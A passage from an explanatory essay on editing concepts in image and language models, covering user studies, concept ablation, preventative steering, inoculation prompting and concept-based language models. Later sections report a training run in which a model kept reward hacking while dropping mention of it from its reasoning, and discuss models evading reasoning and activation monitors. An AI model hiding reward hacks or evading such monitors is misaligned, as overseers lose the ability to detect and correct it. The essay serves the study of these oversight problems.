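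InFiConD's users make each edit with a click instead of redrawing boxes one photograph at a time, and the study ended only when the student model matched its teacher's performance. Honeycutt and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to feedback on a model's inputs. The InFiConD study can't settle this, because it had no group that explored the model without editing it.

Among people who gave feedback to the fake face detector, those who saw its accuracy rise were also more convinced that it had used their corrections than those who saw it stay the same, although it had used none of them. InFiConD's history view could likewise lead users to credit their edits for improvements they didn't cause, because it lists each change in performance next to the user's edits. A second column could show the result of equally long retraining without the new edits.

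### A model that agrees with its user

Huang and colleagues' participants were probably right that their edits had brought the student model closer to their own reasoning, since the edits specified which concepts it should rely on. CoExplain's evaluation measured both this closeness and whether the model got better, which are separate questions.

Chen and colleagues taught 43 people three guidelines, one each for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. They trained the AI on data with different patterns, so that its decisions would often conflict with the guidelines. One group could only read the AI's rules, another could rewrite them by hand, and a third could also ask the software to improve what they had written. Everyone then tried to guess the AI's decisions.

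| | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's house-price decisions guessed correctly, with its rules on screen | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| AI's accuracy on data like its training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on data that fit the guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Average editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The editors were much better at predicting what the AI would do, but partly because it now followed rules they had written. One said, "I know the rule well because I created it". They could have predicted it better without learning anything new about houses. On data like its training data, editing lowered the AI's accuracy by 19 points when people worked alone and by 9 points when they had help. Editing seems to have raised accuracy on data that fit the guidelines, although the overall difference between the groups on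 that data wasn't statistically significant. Whether the edits were good or bad therefore depended on the data the model would be used on. A tool that displayed only the users' understanding, or only one of the two accuracy figures, would have hidden part of this result.

The software also influenced its users, who accepted about 90% of its suggested changes. When it kept dropping the age of a house from one person's rules, that person decided that "maybe I should just follow the AI". Some of the final agreement between users and the software came from users deferring to it.

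Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found a similar gap between agreement and accuracy with test-time interventions. In their larger study, 104 non-professionals played blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model. Some could use sliders to correct its concept scores, such as the total value of their cards. On the roughly 60 moves where players did so, their choice matched the model's original advice 76.7% of the time and its revised advice 83.3%. This is consistent with people sometimes adjusting a model until its advice matches what they already think. Players who used the sliders didn't make significantly more accurate moves.

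Just seeing the concept scores seemed to help. With the more accurate of two models, players who saw the scores chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the model's advice. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined difference was barely significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test for improvement).

In the smaller study, 12 dermatology clinicians each diagnosed ten photographs. The model diagnosed 70% of these photographs correctly. Clinicians agreed with it 81.8% of the time when they left its concept scores alone, and agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they changed a score. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped clinicians trust the model about as much as its accuracy justified. But the clinicians may have used the sliders because they already doubted the diagnosis. Their accuracy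 was almost the same whether or not they used the sliders, at 78.6% and 78.0%.

In most conditions, people's corrections made the concept scores more accurate without improving the model's predictions. Furby and colleagues think the models weighed concepts differently from people. If so, correcting scores can't solve the problem. That is a reason to let people edit the weights, which nobody in these studies could do.

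Furby and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments on letting people steer a model. In one, people labelled images with help from a model. Those who could choose which part of an image the model should focus on were right 72.68% of the time, compared with 73.57% for those who saw fixed predictions. People often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong. In the other, people edited the concepts a recommender system used to describe their interests, and its recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. These people knew better than the recommender what they wanted to read, whereas people who redirect a model's attention in an image may be wrong about where the evidence is.

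## Can the same kind of edit be used on large language models?

Researchers can stop a large language model from relying on a concept while it trains, and some newer systems let people change a concept's effect without retraining. But most language models have no list of named inputs with one weight each, so a request such as "rely less on flattery" can't be carried out by changing one such weight, and its side effects are harder to find.

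### Directions instead of weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict them. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer reads and adds to. In Qwen 2.5 7B, an Alibaba model used in several of the experiments below, the list has 3,584 numbers and passes through 28 layers.

A concept like flattery is usually closer to a direction, meaning a pattern across many of the numbers, than to a single number. If h is the list of numbers and v is a direction of length 1, the concept's score is h · v. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how software can find the direction for a character trait from a written description alone. The software collects activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that don't, averages each set, and subtracts the second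 average from the first. Researchers call the result a persona vector.

A direction for flattery in a language model resembles the CLIP score for "bookcase", but that score has a single weight in the monitor detector, while every later layer of a language model can use the direction and combine it with others. The effect of slightly more flattery therefore depends on the rest of the text and differs for every word the model might produce next. No single number measures the concept's influence, so there is no obvious value to cap.

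### Removing a direction during training

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, in 2025. It removes a concept from the activations while the model trains, so that training can't use the concept to fit the data. For a single direction, the calculation is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If a model's activations were only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and flattery were the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), the flattery score would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose flattery score is zero. CAFT applies the same projection to the slopes that training follows, so training gets no signal to push the activations along v. CAFT removes the projection when training ends.

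This is stricter than a penalty, but a proxy can still replace a removed direction, just as "bookshelf" replaced "bookcase". If the training answers are full of flattery, the model still fits them better by flattering, and it may learn to do so through directions that nobody removed.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT with several other methods in nine experiments on five families of models. In each experiment, the training data showed one trait the model should learn and one it shouldn't. One experiment trained Qwen 2.5 7B on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The aim was to teach it to answer in French without causing emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful advice in one narrow area makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics.

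On average, CAFT was worse than the best methods in the comparison at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. The results varied a lot between experiments, and the confidence intervals were wide. Riché and colleagues were also testing their own method, which did better than CAFT.

### Supplying the trait so that training needn't learn it

Preventative steering works the other way round. During fine-tuning, the software adds the unwanted trait's direction to the activations:

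h′ = h + cv

Here c sets the strength of the steering. Suppose that fitting the data requires the activations to move 2 units towards flattery. Without steering, training changes the weights until they produce the full shift. If the software adds 1.5 units, the weights have to produce only 0.5, and only that 0.5 remains when the software stops adding the vector. If the software adds 3, training has to shift the weights' contribution 1 unit away from flattery, and the finished model flatters less than it did at the start. Effects in real models don't add up this neatly, but the example shows the method's appeal. With CAFT, training can still improve the fit by finding a substitute for the blocked concept, and preventative steering reduces how much a substitute would help.

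It did better than CAFT in Riché and colleagues' comparison, although in four of the nine experiments they kept the best of three vectors. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that persona vectors reduced general misalignment by about 95%, and that finding a vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The paper still rated mixing carefully chosen safety examples into the training data as the best approach. This is similar to correcting a classifier by adding examples, and a person who can't program could more easily write or approve examples than choose a vector's strength.

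A user could describe the trait for either method without writing code, but somebody else would have to run the training and choose a layer and a strength. The experiments measured how the models behaved but didn't test whether such users would choose sensible traits or understand the result.

Inoculation prompting comes closer to a no-code edit, because the user only writes a sentence. The sentence tells the model to show the unwanted trait, such as "flatter the user", and is included in the prompt throughout training and removed afterwards. As with preventative steering, the reasoning is that training changes the weights less when the instruction already produces the trait. According to Riché and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% when they used such prompts in production training.

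The method fails if the model doesn't follow the instruction. It can also hide the trait instead of removing it. In Riché and colleagues' tests, the trait sometimes came back when a later prompt shared keywords with the training instruction or negated it. In the worst case, a user who tells the trained model "don't flatter me" could trigger flattery.

### Side effects that the usual scores miss

In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi favoured preventative steering because it preserved the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked whether the model still refuses harmful requests, which MMLU doesn't cover.

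Researchers fine-tuned three models on data full of hallucinations (made-up claims stated confidently) and raised the steering strength from 0 to 3. Attack success is the share of harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, that the model complied with.

| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
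| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering meant to reduce hallucination did so only partly, and hardly at all on Llama, but it greatly changed refusals. Most of that change had happened by a strength of 1.25, when the hallucination score was still above 96% on every model. MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs, and the answers stayed coherent. Someone who checked only hallucination, MMLU and coherence would have concluded that the edit had done very little.

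In this case the side effect was welcome. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals, and steering may have undone that damage. The results for sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, were smaller and less reassuring. On Llama, attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while a second test found slightly fewer unsafe answers. On the larger Qwen model, attack success did not change, a third measure improved, and unsafe answers on the second test rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. Even so, a tool that reported only one safety test could have shown an improvement, no change or a decline, depending on which test its designer picked.

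Steering a finished model has side effects too. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven of them into one measure and found that no method of editing activations consistently offered a better trade-off than asking for the concept in the prompt. A no-code tool that edits activations should therefore have to outperform prompting.

An edit can also stay in place but lose much of its effect. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes what happened when researchers fine-tuned models that had a steering edit built into their weights. The fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, yet in some cases much of the old behaviour returned. This looks like the compensation that a cap on "bookcase" allows, except that the replacement doesn't appear in any list of concepts. Checking that the edit is still in the weights therefore wouldn't show that it still works,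 so the behaviour needs to be tested again after each round of training.

### Language models built around concepts

Another approach is to give the language model a concept list from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built Steerling-8B this way. Their software labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, and the model learned to predict those concepts along with the text. A concept layer sits just before the output. It adds up its parts, so the score for each possible next word splits exactly:

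score of word y = Σ cₖ(eₖ · W_y) + the part without named concepts

Here cₖ is the score of concept k, eₖ is that concept's direction, and W_y holds the output weights for word y. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "medicine" has a score of 0.8 and that eₖ · W_y is 1.5 for the word "dose" and −0.5 for "goal". The concept then adds 1.2 to the score for "dose" and subtracts 0.4 from the score for "goal".

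This brings back something like a weight, but there is one for every pair of concept and word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, 33,000 concepts would have 3.3 billion of them, against 11,680 in InFiConD. A user can't look through that many, so she can only turn a whole concept up or down and read the output. The last part of the sum also lets information bypass the named concepts, as leakage does in image models, though Madsen and colleagues found that more of each prediction went through the concepts in larger models.

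The loss in ability seems modest. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

*Interpretability without actionability* describes the control as a function that replaces a concept's score with a chosen value. The edit takes effect without retraining, so no other weight can adjust to make up for it. Setting a score is also not quite what a user means by "more influence". Uptuning "medicine" in a linear model makes medical content count for more where it appears, while fixing its score at 0.8 everywhere would push every text towards medicine, even a recipe. Only fixing the score at zero matches an ordinary concept edit, because it cancels all the concept's weights.

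The evidence that such edits correct mistakes is poor so far. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) applied them to Steerling-8B's errors on medical cases, alongside other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, and concluded in its title that these methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". A model can hold the right information and still not use it, and raising a concept's score doesn't necessarily change that. Madsen and colleagues' later paper is more optimistic about steering, but its study with people examined whether the concepts make sense to them, not whether a doctor with no programming experience could use the concepts to fix a wrong answer. The control in the medical tests was also a programming interface, so such a doctor would need someone to build a graphical interface for it.

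### Editing concepts in words

The easiest of these systems for someone who can't program is *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). It classifies photographs, using a language model in place of the final linear step. An ordinary concept model first lists the concepts it finds and a few candidate classes. The language model then uses this list, some solved examples and optional descriptions of each class to pick an answer. The language model's weights never change.

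In one example, the system mistakes a crested auklet, a seabird, for a rhinoceros auklet. The user can correct a concept ("the eye color is white"), add a missing one, such as a forward-arching feather on the head, or tell the model not to rely on one or two concepts alone. She could also write a concept edit in plain English, such as "ignore concepts about bird size during analysis".

However, no limit enforces that sentence. The language model may follow it fully, partly or not at all, and there is no weight to check. The request also applies only to one conversation, so to make it last, someone would have to put it in the instructions for every photograph.

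Chat-CBM raised accuracy on bird species from 75.2% to 81.5%, close to the 82.5% of an ordinary network. Some of that accuracy comes from class descriptions that the user may never look at. With a smaller language model, accuracy was 77.5% with the descriptions and 65.5% without them. Chat-CBM was also tested on six collections of photographs without concept labels, using two labelled examples per class. Based on the accuracy for each collection, it beat one CLIP-based model by an average of 6.9 points and another by 0.7, although He and colleagues' text gives 9.53% and 1.83%. Both CLIP-based models did better than Chat-CBM when trained on all the labelled photographs.

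No human users took part in the editing experiments. For the datasets without concept labels, a second language model, which was given the correct class, chose which concepts to emphasise, remove or add. Within five edits, Chat-CBM outperformed the models trained on all the data. This shows that Chat-CBM responds to good edits, but the edits may have hinted at the correct class, as the concept labels may have in Shi and colleagues' tests.

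Chat-CBM also writes out an analysis before it answers, and users will naturally take this as the explanation for the answer and object to whatever looks wrong. Madsen and colleagues warn that written reasoning can be plausible without reflecting the computation that produced the answer.

### When training penalises what people can read

Google ran into a version of this problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, also reached the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes.

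During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% drop is in suspicious vocabulary, and openly discussed shortcuts may have fallen much less. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and that hacks became more common at the same rate as the signs of them. Then silent hacks would have risen from 11 to about 46, while open ones would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would still have shown a large improvement.

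The run was small and not part of any production model. Google also did a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the first run.

Like a concept edit, this training suppressed a signal that people can read while the rest of the objective still rewarded the behaviour behind it. When InFiConD caps "bookcase", the student must still match its teacher's answers, so another concept may take its place. In Google's run, shortcuts still earned a high score but training penalised mentioning them, so the model could earn the score and avoid the penalty by taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

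A weight in a linear model differs from a language model's written reasoning because the weight is always part of the calculation. Lowering it directly reduces that input's influence on the answer, and any replacement has to appear as a change in another weight. Written reasoning can influence the answer, but a model can also work something out without writing it down, so a sentence may disappear while the computation continues. The penalty was also accidental, and it was applied to text during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own attempts. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often a cap on a weight backfires.

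Someone might well build a tool with a thumbs-down button beside each line of a language model's reasoning. If a user clicked it whenever the reasoning mentioned an irrelevant concept, and the clicks became a training penalty, the tool would do deliberately what Google did by accident. The reasoning would probably look more sensible to the user whether or not the model had stopped using the concept. Penalties on the explanations of image models are safer in this respect when they act on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, because the model can't reduce such a penalty just by leaving a concept out of its explanation.

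### Can people read the inside of the model instead?

If written reasoning is becoming less dependable, researchers can look at the activations instead. Anthropic's interpretability team gave this as one reason for changing its plans in December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

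The team had hoped to explain models completely by splitting them into parts that people can understand, which would have been the closest equivalent to InFiConD's list of weights. This has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has worked better. Anthropic now runs monitors built on such tools in production, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

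*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these tools. One copy of the language model turns a list of activations into a description in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The two copies train together, and a description scores higher the more accurately the second copy rebuilds the activations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

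This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. The descriptions became more informative during training, but a description can help rebuild the numbers and still contain a false detail. Simpler tools also produce errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method that reads concepts from a model's middle layers, partly by discarding noisy inputs and filtering out spurious words. They present the work as preliminary.

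An investigator can still use an imperfect reading as a lead and check it another way. But an edit works only if the reading identifies the right concept and changing that concept changes the model's behaviour. The medical tests of Steerling-8B suggest that changing a concept can fail to change the behaviour even when the reading has identified the right one.

Training against these readings might also teach the model to keep the behaviour while changing what the tool picks up. A developer who lets users edit a language model through one reading tool could use a second tool and a set of behavioural tests only to check the result, not for training.
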